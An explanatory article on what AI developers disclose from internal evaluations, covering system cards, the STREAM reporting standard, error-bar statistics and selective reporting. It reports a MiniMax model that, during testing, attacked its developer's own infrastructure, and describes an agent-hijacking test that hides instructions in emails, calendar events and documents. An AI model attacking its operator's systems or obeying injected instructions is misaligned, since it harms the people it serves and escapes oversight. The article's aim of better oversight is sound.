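# What AI developers should disclose from internal model evaluations, and how regular public reporting could be structured

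## What are internal evaluations, and what do developers publish about them?

AI developers test their models before release and often afterwards. An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer runs or commissions. One test might measure whether a model can find security holes in software, and another how often it gives dangerous medical advice. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. The results also matter to outsiders, because few of them can examine a model before its release. They normally see only what the developer chooses to publish, often a summary score that condenses many test results into one number, such as the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

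### From a question to a decision

An evaluation starts from a question. For example, a developer that has built an agent, a model that can act through other software by reading email or editing files, may want to know whether a stranger could take control of it by hiding instructions in something it reads. Security researchers call this attack agent hijacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested for it in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's test was external, but a developer's internal evaluation would follow much the same steps.

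CAISI's evaluators hid malicious instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document, and tried to make the agent carry out one of four harmful tasks. The three hiding places and four tasks give a task set of twelve combinations.

Evaluators must then decide how much effort to put into the test. In a test of ability, this effort is called elicitation and includes the prompting, tools, training and computing used to bring out a model's full ability. In a hijacking test, the effort goes into the attack. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a set of practice scenarios, kept the one that worked best for each model and each of the twelve combinations, and then ran the chosen attacks on separate test scenarios. A real attacker would also use the best attack available, and the separate test scenarios guard against overrating an attack that worked in practice by luck.

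Each run leaves a transcript, a full record of the model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators, or a program they have written, mark whether the attack succeeded in each run. They use these marks, the item-level results, to calculate the summary score, which here is the percentage of scenarios in which the attack worked. CAISI published its percentages with error bars showing the standard error, which indicates how much a figure might vary by chance. For *n* independent scenarios and a success rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A hypothetical 20% success rate would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points over 50 scenarios and about 1.3 over 1,000, so a reader who sees only the rate cannot tell how precise it is.

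The score also needs a baseline, which is a result from people or an earlier model. CAISI ran the same test on other models, including American ones. For questions about ability, the baseline is often a human expert's result.

The developer would then use the result to decide, for instance, whether to let the agent open strangers' email or to build a filter first. For the most serious dangers, large developers try to make part of this decision in advance. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risk. Many of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an unusually precise threshold from OpenAI for AI that speeds up AI research.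 OpenAI would consider it crossed if its models improved by a full generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if that pace lasted several months.

Information can be lost at every one of these steps before publication, starting with the choice of what to evaluate. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and that most give no reason for choosing those areas over others. If a company then keeps its task set private, readers cannot judge how hard the tasks were. They also cannot tell from a low score alone how thoroughly the company tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

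The most information is lost in scoring, when hundreds of transcripts are reduced to one percentage. An agent that falls for every attack hidden in a document, but none hidden in an email or a calendar event, would score 33% on a test with equal numbers of all three. So would an agent that falls for a third of the attacks in each place. The first agent has an obvious weakness that its developer could fix and its customers could avoid, but the percentage doesn't show it.

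Published documents can also omit the developer's decision. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version, published in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability, which someone who had read only the final version could not know.

### What the tests measure

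The hijacking test is one of several kinds of evaluation, and a low score can be reassuring or uninformative depending on the kind.

A test of ability measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw the ability out. One danger in Meta's framework, for example, is a model that could break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta says to look for the ability to reliably solve complex "capture the flag" challenges at a professional level. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. A model's failure on such a test is reassuring only if the testers did a good job of eliciting its abilities.

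Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is capable of. AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a chat model a set of prompts, records its responses and uses other AI models to judge which responses break a written standard. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, published by MLCommons, describes five grades, from Poor to Excellent, which are given to the system overall and for each type of hazard. The grades are relative, so a good one means that the system appears to carry no more risk than a reference group of available models, within the scope of the test. MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean the system is free of risk.

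Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold up under attack. CAISI's hijacking test is close to this kind, as are attempts at "jailbreaking", which means finding a prompt that makes a model ignore its rules. A low success rate for the attacker is a good sign if the attacks were strong. It is hard to judge what rate is low enough, because developers have not said. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable pass marks, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, and no company scored above 10% on that criterion.

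A developer can justify releasing a model by arguing that it lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. If the first argument fails, the case depends much more on the other two, and so on the evidence for them. A company that stops reporting ability scores once they become alarming, and reports only refusals, has therefore changed its argument for release.

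Test prompts alone can't show whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier or leads patients to put off seeing a doctor, because these effects depend on how people use it over weeks or months. Evidence has to come from studies of users or records of real conversations. The developer holds most of those records, so outsiders have more trouble checking claims about these effects than repeating a test on a model they can download.

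### System cards and risk reports

When developers publish results, they usually put them in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a model report. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, describing its intended uses, how its makers had tested it and where it performed badly. They had fairly small systems in mind, and their two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. They also wanted developers to break results down by demographic group and conditions of use, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some of the people affected. Although model cards were partly meant to correct this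 problem with summary scores, today's system cards often consist of such scores.

OpenAI used the name "system card" for the document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The word "system" covers the model and the protections around it, such as filters and usage rules. Stelling and colleagues found that cards differ in depth even between models from the same company. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

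A risk report assesses the overall risk from a developer's models at a given date, whether or not the company has just released anything. Anthropic is one company that now publishes such reports. They matter most for models that a developer uses only internally, because a risk report can cover a model that has no system card, which developers publish only when they release a model, however capable it is. Safety frameworks contain rules and promises about future tests, with few results or none.

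### How much do developers publish?

In October 2026, the California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine releases (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch, in time to inform decisions about whether to start using the model. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story from 9 October.

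The count covers only published results, and the companies may have run tests that they did not publish. The 31 releases are therefore a minimum for the number of models tested, and they give no estimate of how many went untested. The count does not distinguish a developer that ran no tests, and so does not know how dangerous its model is, from one that ran tests and knows but did not publish the results. The public is equally uninformed in either case, and the SemiAnalysis figures are good evidence for that narrower conclusion.

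The choice of denominator also lowers the percentage. The 857 releases go back to 2021, when published safety testing was rare everywhere, and counting by release gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. A percentage of flagship models, or of users, might be quite different. The reported figures don't include any American or European company, so they cannot show that Chinese developers are worse than others.

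Some direct evidence suggests that testing in China goes beyond the published results. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), and rated nine of them as medium risk. But most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers cannot connect a finding to a product. In other cases, an outsider publishes what the developer has not. CAISI noted when it published the hijacking test that Z.ai had reported no agent-security results of its own for GLM-5.2.

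Practice may have changed since the September cut-off. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported for the state newspaper Global Times that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk around the start of December 2026. MiniMax disclosed that during testing and training its new model, M4, had broken published cryptographic schemes and chained together software flaws to attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax said that it had restricted some capabilities in the public version. Its disclosure shows that companies sometimes volunteer bad news, but it describes striking incidents rather than providing a set of results that others could check.

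The best source for a comparison that includes Western companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, covers 13 companies, which scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba form a middle group with an average of 36. Within that group, DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). On general openness, at least, the two Chinese companies are not far from some of their best-known American rivals.

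Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to run a wide range of tests on their flagship models and publish results, but that outsiders can do little with them. Developers often gave limited insight into their methods and too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can invalidate a score, since a model that saw the questions during training may be repeating memorized answers. Companies were also especially secretive about how people use their products and with what consequences, which is evidence that any test of effects on users would need.

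The index's average was 58 in 2024, and part of the drop since then must reflect changes in how the index is measured rather than less openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the compilers also made the criteria for several of them stricter. Companies cooperated less too, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies reveal more when they fill in the form themselves, and in 2024 those that did made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators in the process. But some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and stricter criteria seem unlikely to explain all of the 29-point fall at Meta or the 37-point fall at Mistral.

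Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what companies have promised to do. They scored the twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unreasonable standard is not the only reason for the low scores. The median for risk governance, which includes external transparency, was 20%.

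Several of the criteria directly affect whether a published result would be meaningful. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it brings out a model's full ability in tests, while five companies scored zero. Outsiders cannot tell that a test is overdue unless the company specifies how often it will run evaluations. Anthropic scored 100% on this criterion and Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90%, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

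These scores have limits. The assessors excluded system cards and research papers, so a company could publish excellent results and still score badly. The assessors disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A company may also do more or less in private than it has promised, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits.

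Outside evaluators could provide some of that missing check. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them, although questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the science of evaluation. When Stelling and colleagues checked the frameworks for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, all twelve companies scored zero.

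## What could developers release beyond a summary score?

A developer can add detail to a summary score in steps. The smallest step is to release one extra number, such as how many questions the test contained, and the largest is to list every evaluation the developer ran. Each step lets readers check something they would otherwise have to take on trust.

### Sample size and uncertainty

The number of questions is the cheapest addition, and with it readers can calculate a score's standard error for themselves. Suppose that two models answer the same 200 questions, and that the first gets 60% right and the second 65%. The standard errors are about 3.5 percentage points for the first model and 3.4 for the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for the gap between two separately reported scores:

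SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(3.46² + 3.37²) ≈ 4.8 points

The 5-point gap is therefore only about one standard error. Its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from −4.5 to +14.5 points. The totals alone are weak evidence that the second model is better.

This calculation assumes that the questions are independent of one another, and often they are not. A reading test may ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong at once. Miller's correction adds a term for questions that belong together:

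SE (clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*))

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two questions, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error for DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It nearly doubled the standard error for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in each of ten languages. Readers therefore need the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

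A model's answers also vary by chance, so it can respond differently each time it is asked the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question several times averages out this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller considers a test with 198 questions, close to the size of the example above. Under plausible assumptions, one answer per question gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, the minimum falls to 7.5 points. A developer that publishes an error bar should therefore also publish the number of runs behind it.

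Published error bars can be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. Outsiders can correct such a mistake only if developers release the underlying results.

### The model, the settings and the baseline

A score is evidence about a product only if the developer tested that product or something close to it. Developers often test several versions before release, some with safeguards and some without. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran the final rounds of its safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

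SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, stated in its 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's filter for biological content off throughout. Readers can infer that the results reflect the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer could easily get from it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* attributes its scores to a "representative launch candidate", which links them to the released model without claiming that the tested and released versions were identical.

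Testing a model without its safeguards does not always show its full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them. Training the model not to refuse may have made it worse at the task. Developers could therefore report results from both versions, which are safer evidence than results from either one alone.

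Elicitation settings can change a score as much as a new model can. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing effort and the best of five attempts. OpenAI states in its August update to GPT-5.6 that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, which most users get, and ability tests at the highest, to find an upper limit. This disclosure lets readers see that the two sets of results describe different conditions of use, and that neither shows how safely the model behaves when it reasons for a long time.

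Developers could also explain a test's answer format, which can affect whether the test detects progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden real progress in a dangerous skill. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so OpenAI was not concealing anything. But readers would have needed an explanation of the format to see that the equal scores might mean the test was too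 easy to show a difference.

A human baseline helps readers understand what a model's score means outside the test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is much more alarming than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered the harder version of the virology test. Human baselines also become less useful as models improve. GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, and a comparison with experts does little to distinguish between two models that have both done so.

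### Results on each question

Item-level results can settle a comparison that the totals leave open. Suppose that the developer in the worked example publishes which of the 200 questions each model solved:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 116 | 4 |
| First model wrong | 14 | 66 |

The totals are still 120 and 130 correct answers, or 60% and 65%. But the models disagree on only 18 questions, and the second model wins 14 of those. For each question, let *d* be the second model's score minus the first's, so that *d* is +1, −1 or 0. Miller's paired standard error is √(Var(*d*)/*n*). If *b* is the number of questions that only the second model solved and *c* the number that only the first solved, this becomes, to a very close approximation:

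SE (paired) = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(18 − 0.5) / 200 ≈ 2.1 points

The same 5-point gap is now about 2.4 standard errors, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 9.1 points. The evidence that the second model is better is now fairly strong, without any further testing.

The earlier formula gave a larger error because it treats the two models' successes as unrelated. In practice models tend to find the same questions easy, and pairing removes that shared variation. The general formula, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores, is:

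SE (paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂)

In the example, *r* is about 0.81. A developer that cannot release its questions, for instance because they concern weapons, could still publish *r* or the paired standard error so that readers could make the right comparison.

Item-level results do not always strengthen a claim. If the second model had solved 40 questions that the first missed, and the first had solved 30 that the second missed, the scores would still be 60% and 65%, but the paired standard error would be 4.2 points and the 5-point gap only 1.2 standard errors. A reader who has only the totals cannot tell these cases apart.

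Comparing more models creates more chances for a difference to appear by luck. Six models make 15 pairs, so a test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time would produce almost one false alarm on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

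Readers can also use item-level results to find faults in the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes correlating the score on each question with the score on all the others, a check that exam boards have long used. Stronger models tend to get a good question right. On some questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the correlation was near zero or negative, which can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

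The same study examined a test of basic deduction in which the answer is always an animal. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 questions by which models did well on them, and the groups matched the correct answers. Almost all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" fell into another. The test therefore partly measured each model's habit of naming a particular animal, which no summary score could have revealed.

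These checks need results from many models. The MMLU analysis used 66, far more than one developer would include in a system card. Item-level releases are therefore most useful when developers use the same format, so that outsiders can combine the results. The researchers built the OpenEval archive to show that this is possible, and it now holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

The main objection is that published questions are more likely to end up in later models' training data. The researchers reply that developers can filter out known questions more easily than unknown ones, and that their proposal lets developers delay releasing questions or keep some private. Filtering depends on developers wanting to do it. Keeping questions private is a stronger protection, but it limits what outsiders can do with them.

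### Transcripts and failed runs

A table of right and wrong answers does not show why a model failed or what the task demanded. Even one example question can help. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues note that without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether an example is typical, since an unusually hard or easy one would mislead readers. Developers can black out dangerous details and still show how difficult the task is.

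With full transcripts, readers can also check the marking. They can see whether a model misunderstood the task, refused it, or had the right idea but lost the mark for using different units. Transcripts expose weak elicitation too, such as when an agent fails repeatedly because it had no working tool. For long agent tasks, reading the transcripts may be the only way for an outsider to judge whether a low score is reassuring.

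Developers should report the number of failed and invalid runs separately. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the software crashes in 20 of the other runs. The success rate is 30% if the developer counts the crashes as failures and 37.5% if it excludes them. Either choice may be defensible, but readers need to know which one the developer made. Refusals raise the same problem, because a model that refuses 40 questions about pathogens may know the answers, and someone who gets past its safeguards would obtain them.

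### The decision and the evaluation inventory

A developer can also state which result would have changed its decision. In an example answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer commits before the test to treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, and to test further if the score is higher. Readers can then check that the developer did not change the threshold after seeing the result.

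Real documents are less definite about which results would change a developer's assessment. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it would have investigated further if it had seen "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories. This tells readers what the tests are for, but without a number they cannot tell how close the model came to needing further investigation. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic published a threshold for each of its tests on Claude Opus 4 but did not explain how results on several tests would combine to raise the model's overall risk level. They accept that it is reasonable to leave room for judgement while the science is young, and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance and explain any later change of mind.

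These additions improve the account of the tests a developer has chosen to report. An inventory of all its evaluations would also show how many it left out. The inventory could be short, with one line per evaluation giving its name, date, model version, and the reason for withholding any results. McCaslin and colleagues include a similar entry in another example answer, where the developer discloses that it tested 12 threat scenarios it cannot safely describe. An inventory reveals selective reporting only if it is complete, and outsiders cannot confirm that without help from someone who has seen the developer's records.

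### The STREAM standard

STREAM is the most detailed attempt to turn such a list of additions into a standard. McCaslin and colleagues, from organizations including GovAI, METR and SecureBio, wrote it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria and applies to question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A developer earns half a point on a criterion for reporting the minimum and a full point for also reporting all or most of the further details.

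| Criterion | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| Purpose | The ability measured and the threat it relates to | Why the test suits the purpose, and its main limits |
| Strength of evidence | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | The score ranges that would count, and whether the developer set them in advance |
| Example | One question and answer | Whether the example is typical |
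| **Test construction and grading** | | |
| Size | Number of questions used | Size of the full test, and how the developer chose a subset |
| Format | Form of the answers | Unusual scoring rules and departures from the designer's method |
| Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| Human grading process | Instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
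| Human grader agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic for it |
| AI grader | The base model | Any modifications |
| AI grading process | Instructions and basis for marks | An example prompt, and number of gradings per answer |
| AI grader validation | Whether the developer compared it with people or another AI grader | Level of agreement |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| Model version | Versions tested, and whether any matched the released model | Likely difference in ability from the released model |
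| Safeguards | Those active in the test, and attempts to bypass them | Effort spent on bypassing them, and effect of refusals |
| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling and tools | Close detail, including limits on computing effort |
| **Model performance** | | |
| Scores | Suitable statistics, such as mean and maximum | Reason for the choice |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
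| Other test conditions | Results, or a statement that there are none | Statistics for each condition, or a reason for having none |
| **Baseline** | | |
| Human participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
| Human scores | Suitable statistics | Uncertainty, and differences from the AI's test |
| Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time actually spent |
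| No human baseline | Reason | Supporting details |
| Alternative comparison | Another reference point | Why it is valid, and main doubts |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion | Level of risk, and effect on decisions | Weight given to each source of evidence |
| Falsification | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance |
| Forecast | Likely improvement in the coming months | Reasons, and when a model may reach a threshold |
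| Time for review | A statement of how long staff had before release | An estimate in figures |
| Disagreement | Whether there were notable doubts or disputes | What they were, and how the developer handled them |

At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives that depend on whether the graders are human or AI and whether there is a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. They allow a developer to leave dangerous details out of the report if it gives them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

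A perfect STREAM score would not mean that the model is safe or even that the tests were good, because a developer could earn full marks for candidly describing a badly designed test. STREAM also covers only the tests that appear in the report, so a developer could describe three evaluations perfectly and omit ten others.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the documentation separately before the whole team agreed on a final score, and the companies had a chance to object. For 8 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned full credit, and for 16, at least one earned half credit or more. No single test's documentation came close to meeting 16 criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in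 part, and another in the same report met 8 of 22. The best-documented test for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

The strengths differed between companies. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores. Each company could therefore improve by disclosing what its rivals already do. None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included example questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the conclusion. These are among the details an outsider would most need to challenge a developer's judgement.

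These results should be read with some caution because the three analysts had all helped write STREAM and were scoring reports that companies had published before the standard existed. They also chose companies that were already among the most open, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. The analysts had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. SecureBio's 2026 reports fit that impression on model versions and safeguards, but SecureBio is an outside tester, so its reports are not evidence that developers' own reports have improved as much.

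### Cards for other purposes

A much larger review, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the basic gaps persist. The researchers built software that gathers published results from many sources and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure examined, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, even though the researchers looked only for minimal settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.

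Developers disclosed fewer settings than third parties in this review. The collection held results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, third parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers supplied none. These figures depend partly on what the software could collect, so a setting mentioned only deep in a developer's technical report may count as missing. Even so, the gap suggests that anyone repeating a developer's test will usually have to search for the settings or guess them.

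Repeating evaluations is valuable because results often differ. Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results from several organizations, scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size, and others will come from different settings.

EvalCards, despite the similar name, are a separate proposal for a short summary of one model's evaluations. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and concluded that reports should be reproducible, accessible and accountable. They then tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an unusually open model, they found one safety score averaged over six datasets, so they could not separate its results on toxicity from those on bias. For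 a small Qwen model from Alibaba, they found no safety tests. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found a Google blog post that described an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings. The trial cards themselves have no columns for sample size or uncertainty, so a reader would have to look up the size of each benchmark to make even the simpler comparison in the worked example.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on each feature. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. An evaluator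 can report the same clean result after a week of restricted access as after three months of full access, and most readers could not have told which it was.

Governments have converged on a looser version of the same list. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. It proposes that evaluators disclose at least a test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends openness by default, with more detail for systems that pose more risk. The guidance has no scoring system and warns against rigid templates, which can encourage companies to game them. This makes it easier to apply to new kinds of test than STREAM, but also makes it harder to hold evaluators to the guidance.

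The Canadian guidance also illustrates why a confidence interval is not enough by itself. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%. A rival with 87 correct answers has an overlapping interval, so readers who have only the totals may have no statistical reason to think it better. But the intervals in the worked example also overlap, and the item-level results there still favoured the second model.

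### The cost of writing and reading the details

Documentation takes time, and developers often write their reports under pressure to release a model. But much of the detail takes little effort to report, because the evaluators already know it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they offer a three-page template. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar point about responses and scores, which every test already produces. The extra work is converting, checking and uploading them.

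Taking new measurements costs much more than writing more about existing ones. In one of STREAM's hypothetical examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour and may each spend up to eight hours on a test, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. Running a test ten times also takes ten times as much computing. STREAM lets developers omit a human baseline if they explain why, so a developer can comply at little cost and still leave readers without the comparison they need.

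Reuel and colleagues argue that forms are a burden because staff must copy the same facts into several documents, and that earlier efforts of this kind had little uptake. They propose filling in the cards automatically, but software can only collect published information. The typical benchmark in their collection had 10.7% of the information they sought, and none linked to a preregistered plan. Automation would reduce duplication, but the people who ran the tests would still have to supply the missing facts.

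Large releases are also hard to read. Nobody will read millions of responses, and a regulator or journalist may not have time for a long system card. A developer can publish in layers, with a short summary that links to tables and then to the underlying files. Evaluation Cards work roughly this way. A reader can trace GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a particular set of 500 problems and the method used to mark them. A summary view replaces technical warnings with plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

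The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the result, and one policy specialist thought it would save a lot of time. Systematic tests with readers are still to come, and Dhar and colleagues also say their format has not been proven useful. The main reason to release detailed results is therefore what specialists can do with them. A statistician with the item-level results can correct a misleading comparison for everyone else, even if few other people open the file.

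## How does selective reporting mislead readers?

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. If a developer published only the better half of its test results, the overall picture would be too favourable, even if every figure were accurate and fully documented. Publishing a random half would also leave readers with less evidence, but that evidence would be a fair sample.

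Selective reporting can mislead readers even when no one intends to deceive them. A team that tries several versions of a model will usually release the one that did best and report only its scores. Unpublished drug trials caused the same problem in medicine. Even if every published trial was sound, the literature as a whole could make a drug look better than it was.

### What developers can select

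The simplest form of selective reporting is leaving out tests, as when a developer runs ten and describes six. A developer can also report the score of its best candidate model when customers will get a different version, or run a test five times and report the highest score rather than the average. In tests of dangerous abilities, lower scores look better, so the temptation is to report the version or run in which the model did worst.

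Developers also choose what to compare their models with. Google DeepMind left human experts out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro comparisons. Nothing suggests that it did this to make the results look less alarming, but readers of a report can rarely tell why a comparison was left out.

Dropping a test is harder to judge, because there is often a good technical reason for it. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test is "saturated" and can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. But if the test was meant to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, saturation is bad news. If the developer switches to a harder test without saying so and the model scores 20%, readers see a reassuringly low score and don't learn that the model answered nearly everything on the original test correctly.

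Developers can change the threshold instead of the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that could help create novel weapons. The old wording covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. In this case, Anthropic published enough for readers to see that its models might well have met the old one.

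### How selection changes the odds

Suppose that a model is dangerous enough that it ought to fail a safety test, but the test is imperfect and the model has a 30% chance of passing. One test will catch it 70% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests of this quality, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83
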